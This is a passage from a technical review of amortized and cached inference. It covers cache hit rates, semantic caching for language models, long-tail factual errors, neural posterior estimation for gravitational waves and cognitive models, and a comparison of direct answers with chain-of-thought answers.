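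Later experiments have found errors in both directions. In *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, participants estimated the probability that a process had changed as they received new signals. They tended to overreact when the signals were noisy and changes were rare, and most often underreacted when changes were common. A learner that responded too similarly in all conditions would make these errors, but the errors alone do not show that practice caused them.

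Some of these errors have other explanations. Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, model base-rate neglect as giving the prior too little weight. They tested the model by showing people sequences of coloured beads from an urn. When evidence arrives in steps, each posterior becomes the next prior, so this error reduces the influence of early evidence at each step. For example, if each step multiplies the prior's log odds by 0.8, a bead's influence falls to about a third after five more beads.

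*Biases and Variability from Costly Bayesian Inference* derives similar forgetting from a penalty on holding precise beliefs, with no role for practice. Unlike this penalty alone, the theory of Dasgupta and colleagues predicts that two people who practise on different queries should give different answers to the same new query.

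## How much does it help that the same questions recur?

Once someone has worked out the answer to a query, a cache can return it however complicated the posterior is. The benefit depends on the hit rate, the share of queries that a stored answer can serve. The highest possible hit rate depends on how unevenly people's queries are spread across the possible ones.

### Common and rare queries

Word frequencies and visits to web pages roughly follow Zipf's law, which says that the frequency of the $r$-th most common item is proportional to $1/r^s$. The exponent $s$ is often close to 1. When $s$ is exactly 1, the most common item comes up twice as often as the second and ten times as often as the tenth.

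A cache's hit rate is the total probability of the queries it stores, so the best cache of size $C$ holds the $C$ commonest queries. If there are $N$ possible queries, its hit rate is

$$H = \frac{\sum_{r=1}^{C} r^{-s}}{\sum_{r=1}^{N} r^{-s}}$$

With a million possible queries, this gives:

| Stored answers | Exponent 0.8 | Exponent 1 | Exponent 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 21% | 52% | 82% |
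| 10,000 | 36% | 68% | 91% |
| 100,000 | 61% | 84% | 97% |

With an exponent of 1, a cache that stores 1 percent of the queries answers 68 percent of the traffic. After that, each tenfold increase in size adds only 16 percentage points.

The hit rate also depends on how many rare queries there are. With a trillion possible queries instead of a million, a cache of 10,000 answers would have hit rates of about 2, 35 and 86 percent for the three exponents. If the exponent is 1 or less, the hit rate of any fixed-size cache falls towards zero as the number of possible queries grows.

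The formula assumes that the cache holds answers to the most common queries from the start. Many real caches add answers as queries arrive and discard old ones to make room, so the order of the queries matters. *Semantic Caching for OLAP via LLM-Based Query Canonicalization (Extended Version)* (2026) reports that, in tests on a database of New York taxi trips, a cache at half its full size answered 73 percent of queries in a Zipfian order, 48 percent in a random order and 5 percent in an interleaved order.

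### The chance that the next question is new

One can estimate how often new questions will arrive without knowing the exponent or the number of possible queries. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If a log contains $n$ queries and $n_1$ of them appear exactly once, then

$$P(\text{next query is new}) \approx \frac{n_1}{n}$$

To see why, suppose the queries are independent draws from a fixed distribution, so that every ordering of the log is equally likely. The last query was new when it arrived if it appears nowhere else in the log. Each of the $n$ queries is equally likely to have come last, and $n_1$ of them appear only once, so the chance that the last query was new is $n_1/n$. The next query is compared with a log that is only one entry longer, so its chance of being new is almost the same.

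Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, studied 120,000 web searches that a benchmark had grouped by meaning. About 30 percent were the only member of their group. If the searches were a random sample, roughly 30 percent of further searches would be new questions. This estimate will be too low if people's interests change, for example after a major news event. In the Zipf example with an exponent of 1, the share of new questions would be about 31 percent after 100,000 queries and 15 percent after a million.

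### Different questions with the same answer

A stored answer can be correct for a new question that differs from the earlier one. *Margin-based Decomposed Amortized Inference* (Kundu, Srikumar and Roth, 2013) introduced a way to prove that a stored answer is right for a new problem.

They worked on language tasks such as semantic role labelling, which identifies who did what in a sentence. A classifier scores each possible label for each phrase. A program called a solver then searches for the combination of labels with the highest total score, subject to constraints such as which roles a verb allows. This search is intractable in the worst case, but many sentences have the same best combination.

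Suppose the solver has already handled one sentence, and A, B and C are the only allowed combinations:

| Combination | Stored sentence | First new sentence | Second new sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| B | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 6.5 |

The best combination for the stored sentence is A, and it leads by a margin $\delta$ of 3. For a new sentence with the same allowed combinations, let $d$ be the fall in A's score and $\Delta$ the largest rise in any other combination's score. The margin theorem states that A is still the best if

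$$d + \Delta \le \delta$$

The reason is that no rival can overtake a leader that is ahead by $\delta$ if the leader's fall and the rival's rise total at most $\delta$. For the first new sentence, the total is 1 + 1 = 2, so the cache can return A. For the second, it is 1 + 2.5 = 3.5, so the test fails and the solver must run, even though A is still the best.

Finding $\Delta$ exactly can be as hard as solving the new problem, so Kundu and colleagues used an easily calculated upper bound instead. With this bound, the test never certifies a wrong answer, but it fails more often than necessary.

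They filled the cache with solved problems from a large collection of news text, then tried it on other sentences. The solver was needed for 32.7 percent of role-labelling problems and 28.2 percent of problems in a second task, identifying people, places and organisations and the relations between them. *On Amortizing Inference Cost for Structured Prediction* (Srikumar, Kundu and Roth, 2012) had introduced an earlier test, which left 41 percent of role-labelling problems and 59.5 percent of problems in the second task to the solver. Running time fell less than the number of solver calls, because searching the cache also takes time. Role labelling took 45.9 percent as long as with the solver alone, and the second task took 58.1 percent as long.

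These guarantees cover only the single best combination, not the posterior. If the scores in the table were log probabilities (up to a constant), A's probability would be 95 percent for the stored sentence and 72 percent for the first new one. The cache would return the right labels, but the stored probability would be off by 23 percentage points.

### New questions made of familiar parts

Long sentences rarely have exactly the same structure, but shorter stretches within them often do. The news collection had far fewer distinct part-of-speech sequences than sentences, especially among short sentences, and a few sequences were much more common than the rest.

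Kundu and colleagues used this by temporarily dropping some constraints. For example, if a sentence mentions five or more people, places or organisations, the method separates the first four from the rest and drops the constraints that link the two groups. It then looks for a certified answer to each part. If the combined answer breaks a dropped constraint, the method penalises this and tries again. If the combined answer meets all the constraints and another standard condition, it is provably the best. If this doesn't happen within a set number of rounds, or a part has no certified answer, the solver handles the whole sentence.

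In role labelling, dropping the constraint that limits each verb to its own list of roles let problems about different verbs share stored answers. The solver was then needed for only 16.6 percent of problems, about half as many as before. On the other task, the share fell only from 28.2 to 25.4 percent, and the total time rose slightly.

A trained network can also learn which parts tend to go together. Pan and Srikumar (2018), in *Learning to Speed Up Structured Output Prediction*, trained a small classifier on a solver's past outputs and used it to guide a fast search. When finding entities and relations, the search was faster than the solver without losing accuracy, although it did not certify individual answers.

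Recent caches apply the same idea to requests for computation. A database that has stored monthly sales can answer a new question about the year by adding them up. On a set of business queries designed to move between levels of detail, deriving answers this way raised the hit rate from 37 to 80 percent with no wrong answers, according to *Semantic Caching for OLAP via LLM-Based Query Canonicalization (Extended Version)*.

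Without an exact rule like addition, a cache returns some wrong answers. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) describes a cache that stores reusable programs for producing answers. On 10,000 synthetic shopping requests that differed only in their details, it had a hit rate of over 97 percent, and about 2 percent of the hits were wrong. When the wording also varied, the hit rate fell to 84 percent and errors became more common. *CacheSpec* (2026) reports a hit rate that rose from 25 percent over the first 100 requests to 93 percent over 2,446, but the accuracy of the hits did not rise steadily and dipped to 90 percent at one point.

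People seem to reuse parts of earlier inferences too. In *Remembrance of Inferences Past*, Dasgupta and colleagues (2018) asked participants which other objects were likely to be in a scene that contained a particular object. The wording of the first question changed people's answers to the second, but only when the two questions were related. This goes beyond Gershman and Goodman's experiment, in which the first question was an exact step in answering the second. When participants were under extra mental load, their answers suggested that they had stored summaries of earlier inferences, not whole distributions. A summary takes less memory, but it can bias the next answer.

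### How often do real questions repeat?

Estimates of how often real queries repeat vary widely, partly because studies count different things. *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* (2026) cites studies from 2001 to 2003 for a figure of about 33 percent of web searches. *MeanCache* (2024) reports that 31 percent of a person's ChatGPT queries closely resembled one of that person's earlier queries. However, its study had only 20 participants, including university professors and graduate students, and similar queries do not always have the same answer.

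The figures are lower when researchers count only the queries for which an earlier answer would be good enough. *SCALM* (2024) found that answers to similar queries could serve 4.5 percent of queries in one collection of chatbot conversations and 7.5 percent in another.

Automated traffic can make repetition look more common than it is. WildChat is a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it contains large groups of near-identical automated prompts. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), a filter for repeated seven-word phrases cut one English subset from 1,016,665 conversations to 247,830. Some of the removed prompts probably used the same template with different contents, so an answer stored for one would not have worked for another.

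### Matching questions by meaning

A semantic cache is designed to recognise the same question in different words. It converts each query into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. If a new query is similar enough to a stored one, the cache returns the stored answer. Otherwise, a language model writes a new one.

Similar wording does not guarantee the same answer. Xin and Abouelseoud (2026), in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, give the example of "How do I pause my subscription" and "How do I cancel my subscription", which have very similar embeddings. They measured how the required similarity affects hits and errors on 150,000 web searches and 60,000 chat prompts:

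| Queries | Required similarity | Answered from the cache | Given a wrong stored answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web searches | 0.80 | 85.6% | 34.3% |
| Web searches | 0.97 | 28.1% | 4.7% |
| Web searches | 0.99 | 10.9% | 1.4% |
| Chat prompts | 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% |
| Chat prompts | 0.97 | 72.8% | 5.2% |
| Chat prompts | 0.99 | 36.1% | 2.7% |

Both percentages are shares of all queries, so about one in six reused answers to web searches was wrong at a similarity of 0.97. The chat prompts have higher hit rates largely because a language model generated up to 23 paraphrases of each one for the benchmark.

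Cui and colleagues designed a cache that maximises hits while keeping wrong answers below a chosen share of all queries. With a limit of 1 percent, it answered 6.9 percent of web searches, compared with 3.5 percent for vCache, an earlier method that learns a separate rule for each stored answer. With a limit of 2 percent, the figures were 11.9 and 6.6 percent.

Up to 70 percent of these searches had the same meaning as another in the stream, so the main obstacle was recognising repeats. Popular questions were the easiest to answer from a cache. In groups of at least 20 searches with the same meaning, 96 percent of searches repeated an earlier one, and the new cache gave nearly twice as many correct answers as vCache.

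Xin and Abouelseoud estimated that a perfect checker for borderline matches would raise the hit rate on web searches by up to 28 percentage points at the same error rate. A small off-the-shelf language model used as the checker did worse than requiring higher similarity for a match. After training on labelled examples from the same searches, it did better, but the gain was at most 2.3 points when they chose its settings on earlier data.

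A large language model can be a much better checker. Singh, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures*, tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 borderline pairs, and it agreed with human reviewers on 99. But running a large model for each borderline query uses some of the computation the cache was meant to save. They propose running the checker in the background instead, which means it helps only with later repeats.

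The error rates are uncertain because the benchmarks' labels contain mistakes. Xin and Abouelseoud found that about 80 percent of the matches labelled wrong at similarities between 0.97 and 0.99 were actually acceptable. Cui and colleagues found the opposite problem on web searches, where human reviewers rejected answers that had been labelled acceptable. Comparisons between methods are more reliable than the absolute error rates.

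Benchmarks may also overstate how often borderline matches are useful. Xin and Abouelseoud studied real customer-service messages to Amazon that had a similarity of 0.80 to 0.97 to an earlier message. Amazon had sent nearly the same reply to both in only 1 to 1.5 percent of cases, although a different reply might sometimes have been acceptable. For the telecoms company Comcast, the share rose from 1.0 to 5.2 percent over time, and a checker trained on the earlier messages did worse on later ones than an untrained checker.

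Even when a new question matches a stored one perfectly, the cache repeats any mistake in the original answer. In one set of tests in *Many Steps into One* (2026), a language model was right only 8 to 38 percent of the time, and 62 to 92 percent of the answers that a vCache-style cache reused were wrong. The cache's error limit did not prevent this, because it only restricts how often the cache disagrees with the model. Likewise, a cache of poor approximations to a posterior will keep returning them.

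### Rare facts

Language models also store information in their weights, and they are less accurate about things that rarely appear in their training data. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal and colleagues (2023) counted the training documents relevant to each trivia question. The largest BLOOM model correctly answered about 25 percent of questions that had around ten relevant documents, and more than 55 percent of those that had around 10,000.

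More recent models are still less accurate about rare subjects. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), GPT-5's factual accuracy in long answers was 0.74 to 0.88 for well-known subjects and 0.50 to 0.63 for rare ones. Models newer than GPT-5 may have narrowed this gap.

Models can fail on rare subjects by leaving facts out or by getting them wrong. *Beyond Questions* (2026) separates the two by measuring recall, the share of known facts that a model produces, and precision, the share of its statements that are correct:

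| Model | Recall, least popular subjects | Recall, most popular | Precision, least popular | Precision, most popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.63 |

GPT-5.4 mostly left out facts about obscure subjects, while DeepSeek V3.2 also made more mistakes about them. Mistakes are more serious than omissions for probability questions, because a predictor can fall back on a prior if it detects that a fact is missing, but an invented fact may make it confidently wrong. According to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on rare facts, models often make fluent but false statements about rare topics instead of expressing uncertainty.

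### Why context makes questions rare

A question can be rare even if each of its details is common. Suppose a query has ten relevant details, and each appears in 20% of earlier queries, independently of the others. In a log of a million earlier queries, each detail appears about 200,000 times. But the chance that a particular earlier query matches all ten is $0.2^{10}$, or about 1 in 10 million, so the log probably contains no complete match. Real details often occur together, which makes matches more likely, but each additional relevant detail still reduces the number of matches.

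Conversations add details quickly, because the meaning of a message depends on what came before. When someone is booking cinema tickets, the correct reply to "Yes, that's right" depends on the film and time. Atalar, Beyene and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Semantic Caching for Low-Cost LLM Serving*, used a language model to judge whether a reply from one conversation would be acceptable in another. When the messages were identical but the histories differed, the reply was acceptable 45 percent of the time in ticket booking and 22 percent in maths tutoring.

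Open-ended conversations had even less to reuse. In WildChat, no cache that Atalar and colleagues tested could safely answer more than about 2 percent of follow-up messages with a reply from another conversation. They counted a cache as safe if the judge accepted at least 80 percent of its replies. Ticket-booking conversations follow a common pattern, so a cache could safely answer 39 percent of follow-ups when a trained model predicted which replies were reusable, and 17 percent when it relied only on embedding similarity.

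A cache that ignores context makes many errors. *Grounded Cache Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested a simple semantic cache on conversations that change subject, with some near matches included deliberately. The cache gave unsafe answers to between 26 and 51.5 percent of queries. In the worst case, adding checks on the supporting evidence reduced unsafe answers from 51.5 to 1.5 percent, but the cache then answered only 2 percent of queries.

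Familiar parts are more useful when there is a known rule for combining them. For example, the clinic's log-odds formula is exact even for a combination of symptoms that nobody has seen before. A network that had learned the formula could therefore help with a patient whose symptoms match nothing in a cache of whole answers.

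## How often do trained inference networks get real datasets right?

A network that has learned a general formula can answer new queries, but real data may not follow the model that generated its training examples. In Kucharský and Bürkner's mixture-model study, the network's answers were badly wrong for two of the 11 real datasets. Li and colleagues tested a workflow on more than 34,000 datasets, about 23,500 of them real. The workflow accepts the network's answer if the data pass a check, and otherwise does more computation at query time.

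### The three steps

After training a network on simulated data, the workflow handles each new dataset as follows:

1. The network produces 2,000 draws from its approximate posterior. If the dataset resembles the training data, the workflow accepts them.
2. Otherwise, it corrects the draws with a form of importance sampling and accepts the result if the weights are well behaved.
3. If they are not, it runs Markov chain Monte Carlo, usually starting from the network's draws.

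The first check reduces a dataset $y$ to a short list of summary numbers $s(y)$, which the network usually learns during training. It then calculates the Mahalanobis distance from the training data, whose summaries have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$:

$$D(y) = \sqrt{(s(y) - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s(y) - \mu)}$$

When a dataset is summarized by a single number, its distance is how many standard deviations that number is from the training average. The workflow flags a dataset as out-of-distribution if its distance is greater than that of 95 percent of the training simulations.

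The second step gives each draw $\theta$ the weight $p(y \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)/q(\theta \mid y)$, where $q$ is the network's posterior. The weights are all equal if the network is exactly right, but a few heavily weighted draws can dominate the result if it is badly wrong. Pareto-smoothed importance sampling fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest weights (134 of the 2,000 here) and replaces them with smoothed values. The distribution's shape parameter, $\hat{k}$, measures how heavy the tail is. Li and colleagues accept values up to 0.7, because above that the number of draws needed for a reliable answer soon becomes impractical.

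For example, suppose the posterior is a bell curve and the network gets the centre right but makes the curve too narrow, with a standard deviation $r$ times the correct one. The theoretical value of $k$ is $1 - r^2$, so the answer passes if $r$ is at least 0.55. A curve that is too wide always passes, because no draw can have an enormous weight. The check can still miss a separate peak if the network leaves it out entirely, because no draws land there.

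The third step runs 2,048 short chains in 16 groups, with every chain in a group starting from the same point. A statistic called nested $\hat{R}$ compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. If the statistic is below 1.01, the starting points no longer matter much and the workflow accepts the draws.

Li and colleagues tried this on four problems. The first estimates the distribution of extreme values, such as yearly maximum sea levels, and the second is a regression for yes-or-no data. The other two use real data, one from mice responding to visual stimuli and the other from people making quick choices in an online test.

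| Problem | Datasets | Accepted at step 1 | Accepted at step 2 | Accepted at step 3 | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme values | 1,000 | 523 | 357 of 477 | 87 of 120 | 33 |
| Bernoulli regression | 10,000 | 9,519 | 425 of 481 | 56 of 56 | 0 |
| Mouse behaviour | 8,526 | 7,213 | 1,215 of 1,313 | 69 of 98 | 29 |
| Human decisions | 15,000 | 13,498 | 827 of 1,502 | 554 of 675 | 121 |

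Analyzing the human decisions took 11 hours, including training, compared with an estimated 193 hours for running Markov chain Monte Carlo on every dataset. Only 4.5 percent of the datasets reached the third step, but that step took 80 percent of the time.

### What the acceptance rates mean

The first step's pass rates of 52, 95, 85 and 90 percent measure how closely the data resemble the training data, not how accurate the answers are. The threshold guarantees that about 95 percent of datasets pass when nothing has changed since training. The Bernoulli datasets came from the same distribution as the training data, so about 95 percent of them would pass with any network, whether or not its answers were accurate.

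The extreme-value figure also depends on the researchers' choice to draw the test parameters from a prior twice as wide as the one used in training. The figures for mice and people are more informative. The check flagged 15 percent of the mouse datasets and 10 percent of the human ones, compared with the 5 percent expected without a shift, so most of the real data looked like the simulations.

The thermometer example shows that resemblance does not determine accuracy. With a prior mean of 20 degrees, a prior standard deviation of 2 and noise of 1, the check would accept readings between about 15.6 and 24.4. It would accept a reading of 24 even if the network always answered 20, though the correct posterior mean is 23.2. It would reject a reading of 30 even if the network had learned the exact formula and so answered correctly.

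Li and colleagues compared answers with reference posteriors from long Markov chain Monte Carlo runs, using up to 100 datasets for each step of each problem. One of their measures is the total variation distance, calculated separately for each parameter and then averaged. They treat an average below 0.2 as good. The accepted network answers were good for most datasets but poor for some, and they were less accurate than the answers from the later steps. The standard is fairly lenient, since at a distance of 0.2 some probabilities are off by 20 percentage points.

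In the three problems with shifted data, the rejected answers were clearly worse than the accepted ones, so the check caught many of the worst cases. In the Bernoulli problem, a larger distance from the training data did not mean a worse answer. All 481 flagged datasets there were false alarms, yet 56 (12 percent) then failed the importance sampling check. If the accepted answers were no better, roughly 1,100 of them would have failed it too. The importance sampling check is stricter than comparing parameters one at a time because it tests all ten jointly. Li and colleagues suggest applying it to every dataset when accuracy is especially important.

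### Merging black holes

Astronomers who study gravitational waves already apply importance sampling to every answer. When two black holes merge, they send out ripples in space that detectors record as a faint signal buried in noise. The unknowns are 15 numbers, including the masses, spins, distance and position in the sky. In *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference* (Dax, Green and colleagues, 2022), a network called DINGO proposes a posterior and importance sampling corrects it. The quality of the proposal is measured by the sampling efficiency,

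$$\epsilon = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{n \sum_i w_i^2}$$

where $w_i$ are the weights of the $n$ draws. At an efficiency of 4 percent, 100,000 draws from the network are worth about 4,000 draws from the posterior.

A low efficiency can come from many small errors. If a posterior has 14 independent Gaussian parameters and the network misplaces the centre of each by 0.48 standard deviations, the efficiency is about 4 percent. The total variation distance is 0.19 for each parameter and 0.63 for all 14 together, so the answer might be good enough for a question about one mass but not for one about every parameter at once.

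Dax and colleagues checked their network, DINGO, against standard samplers on two real gravitational-wave events. For GW151012, their figures imply a total variation distance of at most 0.33 for the network's worst parameter, a combination of the two masses. After correction by importance sampling, the limit was below 0.07 for every parameter, and the answer was closer to the reference than a second standard sampler's. Across 42 events, the median sample efficiency was 10.9 percent with one model of the signal and 4.4 percent with another. With the second model, a standard sampler would need several months per event, while DINGO with importance sampling took about ten hours.

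A newer version can handle different combinations of detectors and frequency ranges without retraining. In *Flexible Gravitational-Wave Parameter Estimation with Transformers*, Kofler, Dax and colleagues (2025) used it to analyse 48 real events. The median efficiency was 4.2 percent, compared with 1.4 percent for an older type of network on the 30 events it could handle. Efficiency was at least 10 percent for 14 events, between 1 and 10 percent for 25, and below 1 percent for these nine:

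| Event | Efficiency | Known noise burst in the data |
|---|---|---|
| GW191204_110529 | 0.07% | No |
| GW200306_093714 | 0.09% | No |
| GW190513_205428 | 0.16% | Yes |
| GW191127_050227 | 0.28% | Yes |
| GW200129_065458 | 0.29% | Yes |
| GW190426_190642 | 0.79% | No |
| GW190620_030421 | 0.81% | No |
| GW190727_060333 | 0.84% | Yes |
| GW190925_232845 | 0.86% | No |

The detector collaboration's standard is 5,000 effective draws. This is easy to reach at 1 percent efficiency, but GW191204_110529 would need about 7 million draws. Noise bursts, known as glitches, explain only some of the failures. Four of the nine glitch-affected events had efficiencies below 1 percent, as did five of the other 39. In the 2022 study, DINGO also performed poorly on GW191204_110529 under one signal model. Dax and colleagues linked this to the event's mass being near the edge of the training range.

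Of the 84 black hole mergers detected in the observing run, only these 48 fell within the ranges of mass and distance used to train the network. One could therefore say the network worked well on 39 of 48 events or on 39 of 84.

More precise data make the problem harder, as the stability results of Sprungk and of Cvetković and Lie would suggest. Kofler and colleagues' median efficiency on simulated signals was 26.9 percent with one detector, 6.8 percent with two and 3.3 percent with three. *Accurate and efficient simulation-based inference for massive black-hole binaries with LISA* (2026) shows the same pattern in tests of DINGO on simulated data for a planned space-based detector. Efficiency was 50 percent for a source with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 87, 12 percent for one at about 500 and 0.05 percent for one at about 1,000.

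Even when a network's answer needs correcting, starting from it can save a lot of time. In *Rapid Multiparameter Gravitational-Wave Tests of General Relativity with Neural Posterior Estimation*, Su, Yang and Wang (2026) added six parameters that measure possible departures from general relativity. Their corrected answers for two real events agreed with independent standard analyses. Excluding training, the corrected answers took 38 minutes and 4.4 hours to compute, while the standard analyses took 177 and 238 hours. This speed also let them analyse 1,000 simulated signals, which showed that one event's slight disagreement with the theory could easily be due to noise.

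### When the model is wrong

A glitch causes two problems. The network wasn't trained on glitches, so its answer may be far from the posterior. The model also assumes Gaussian noise, so it can't describe the process that produced the data. Statisticians call such a model misspecified, and even its exact posterior may be misleading. Importance sampling can fix the first problem but not the second, because it corrects the answer towards the posterior under the assumed model.

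A very low efficiency can signal either problem. When Dax and colleagues gave DINGO a recording that contained a glitch but no gravitational wave, the efficiency was about 0.001 percent. Kofler and colleagues initially got 0 percent for GW190517_055101 whenever they included data from the detector in Hanford, Washington. Their noise estimate had missed some excess noise around 500 hertz, and a better one raised the efficiency to about 2 percent. Detector noise also drifts during an observing run. *Adapting to noise distribution shifts in flow-based gravitational-wave inference* (2022) proposes training on synthetic noise levels and compares this with training on levels measured at the start of the run or throughout it.

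Misspecification is common in psychology, where participants get distracted or press a key by accident. In *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models*, Wu, Radev and Tuerlinckx (2024) studied the drift diffusion model, a standard model of quick decisions. It assumes that evidence builds up randomly until it reaches one of two thresholds. It also includes a fixed delay for seeing the stimulus and moving a finger, and this delay must be shorter than the fastest response. If someone whose delay is normally 300 milliseconds accidentally presses a key after 50, the model has to put the delay below 50.

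On clean simulated data, the network was about as accurate as Markov chain Monte Carlo. The typical error in the speed of evidence build-up was 0.113 for the network and 0.115 for the sampler, although the network's posterior for the delay was about 25 percent too wide. Wu and colleagues note that contaminated data affects networks more than samplers. They therefore add outliers from a heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution to the training data, which greatly increased the share of bad observations the network could tolerate. In effect, the network then learns the posterior for a different model that includes outliers.

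Networks can also be overconfident, giving posteriors that are too narrow. In 2022, *A Crisis in Simulation-Based Inference?* by Hermans and colleagues found that all the main methods of the time could produce overconfident posteriors. The usual training penalty should discourage this. If the posterior is a bell curve, an answer half as wide adds 0.81 nats to the average penalty, while one twice as wide adds only 0.32. But the penalty is averaged over the simulations, so it does little to prevent overconfidence on unusual data. For example, the 95 percent regions from Sun and colleagues' network often missed the true values on samples larger than those in training. Li and colleagues review later fixes, including changes to the training objective and corrections applied afterwards, such as importance sampling.

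### One network for many models

Most of these networks work for only one model, so a psychologist who adds a parameter has to train a new network. Huang, Schumacher and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling*, trained one network, CogFormerV2, for 14.6 billion versions of three decision models. The versions differ in which parameters are unknown and which experimental conditions affect them. Training took about a day on one graphics processor and used 192 million simulated datasets, so it covered at most about 1.3 percent of the versions.

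In calibration tests on 1,000 randomly chosen versions, the network's stated probabilities were off by about 2 percentage points on average. Huang and colleagues also compared it with networks trained for a single version and found that its typical parameter errors were 9 to 17 percent larger. They call this difference an amortization gap. The gap was wider for a fourth type of model absent from the original training. After some extra training, the network's typical error on that type was 0.134, compared with 0.076 for specialised networks.

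They also fitted real data from three experiments and used the results to simulate new responses. The simulated reaction times differed from the real ones by 15 to 110 milliseconds on average, depending on the experiment. This check can't separate the network's errors from flaws in the decision models.

Another option is to split a new problem into pieces that an existing network can handle. *Divide-and-conquer* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does this for drift diffusion experiments with any number of conditions, using a network trained on two conditions. With three conditions, one can split each condition's trials in half and form three pairs: first with second, first with third, and second with third. The network gives a posterior for each pair, and the method combines them by averaging their draws, giving more weight to the more precise posteriors.

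Each trial appears only once, so no evidence is lost or counted twice. The prior is counted three times, which importance sampling corrects. The averaging step is exact only when the posteriors are Gaussian, which is approximately true with enough trials. In simulations with 100 to 500 trials per condition, the method's accuracy and uncertainty were comparable to those of Markov chain Monte Carlo.

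### Reusing local posteriors

Networks often do poorly when thousands of unknowns depend on each other, but the individual parts of such a problem can be simple. *Semi-Amortized Bayesian Inference with Reusable Local Posteriors* (Stevenson, Bürkner and colleagues, 2026) uses this to analyse the maths scores of 256,416 pupils in 10,820 schools. Once the values for a country are known, the posterior for each of its schools depends only on that school's pupils, so one small network can handle every school. A Markov chain alternates between updating the shared values and using the networks to generate new draws for each school and country.

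The exact answer was available for this model. A classifier trained to tell the network's draws from the exact ones was right 50.8 percent of the time for the nine shared parameters, barely better than guessing, and 76.4 percent of the time for all 21,757 parameters together. The exact method was ten times faster, so the comparison was useful only as a test of accuracy.

The second application was a model of bicycle hires in New York. On a subset of 200 stations, the averages for the shared parameters were within 0.26 posterior standard deviations of a standard sampler's. But the classifier always distinguished the two methods' full sets of draws, probably because of a small, consistent error in one type of local parameter. With all 1,427 stations, the new method finished in 157 minutes. One version of the standard analysis ran out of memory, and Stevenson and colleagues stopped another after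 a day.

The third application was a decision model whose likelihood nobody can calculate. On simulated groups of 500 people, the typical error in the group averages was 0.120, compared with 0.377 for a network that inferred the whole posterior directly. The direct network looked well calibrated because it mostly returned the prior for the differences between people. Without retraining, the small network for individuals also helped fit a larger model with 30,402 parameters to data from 5,015 people in 11 minutes.

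Errors can accumulate when a network is used repeatedly inside a Markov chain. Stevenson and colleagues proved that a network can have an arbitrarily small average error and still make the chain's final answer almost completely wrong. Their proof uses two yes-or-no unknowns, A and B. In one version, B has a 2 percent probability of being true. The network is accurate when B is false, but when B is true it gives A a probability of 99.99 percent instead of 50. Its average error is only 0.08 nats because B is rarely true. But when A is true, B is very likely to stay true, so the chain rarely leaves that state and its final answer gives B a probability of 98 percent. They found no failure this extreme in their applications, and they report that longer training reduces such errors.

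## Which questions do language models answer as well without step-by-step reasoning?

Astronomers can correct a network's answer because they can calculate how well each hypothesis fits the signal, but nobody can do that calculation for most questions in ordinary language. A rougher test is to have a language model answer each question twice, once immediately and once after writing out its reasoning. Written reasoning is query-time computation, so if the immediate answers are just as accurate, the model probably didn't need that computation.

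Ding, Yang and Liu (2026), in *ThinkJev*, made this comparison on 8,359 multiple-choice questions. They used Qwen3.5-27B, an open model that can answer with or without reasoning first. Its answers break down as follows:

| | Right after reasoning | Wrong after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right immediately | 59% | 3% |
| Wrong immediately | 24% | 14% |

Reasoning turned a wrong answer into a right one for 24 percent of the questions. It made no difference for another 14 percent, which the model got wrong both with and without reasoning. The model reasoned only once per question, so chance explains some of the changes in both directions.

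### Why the comparison is only a rough guide

A large model does more than look up an answer when it responds immediately. One pass goes through dozens of layers, so the model can do some intermediate steps without writing them down.

How much a model can do in one pass also depends on its training. In *What Can't Jev Decide?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a list of options in one pass. Jev correctly answered 74 percent of the 92 test questions that Qwen3.8-27B got wrong in one pass but usually got right after reasoning, so whether a question needs written reasoning depends partly on the model. But training a model to reason doesn't necessarily improve its immediate answers. Yang and colleagues built small one-pass models from versions of Qwen3.5 with and without reasoning training, and the two kinds were equally accurate on the same test.

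A model's accuracy without step-by-step reasoning depends heavily on the choice of questions. In one pass, Qwen3.8-27B correctly answered 60 percent of Ding and colleagues' questions and 87.5 percent of the 738 in Yang and colleagues' test. Neither set is a random sample of what people ask. The first contains many computer-generated puzzles. The second consists mostly of banking enquiries and questions about medical research, and it leaves out questions that the model often got wrong even after reasoning.

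Settings that limit reasoning are hard to compare too. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports that, on their providers' lightest settings, models differ about a hundredfold in how many reasoning tokens they use. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports accuracies of 68 to 95 percent on two collections of exam questions when models could write at most 32 tokens. But writing 32 tokens takes 32 passes through the model, so a model could still do a short calculation.

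### Mathematics and symbols

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared direct answers with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step. Across 1,218 comparisons, reasoning raised average scores by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 points on mathematics and 6.9 points on logic. In the remaining categories, the average rose only from 56.1 to 56.8.

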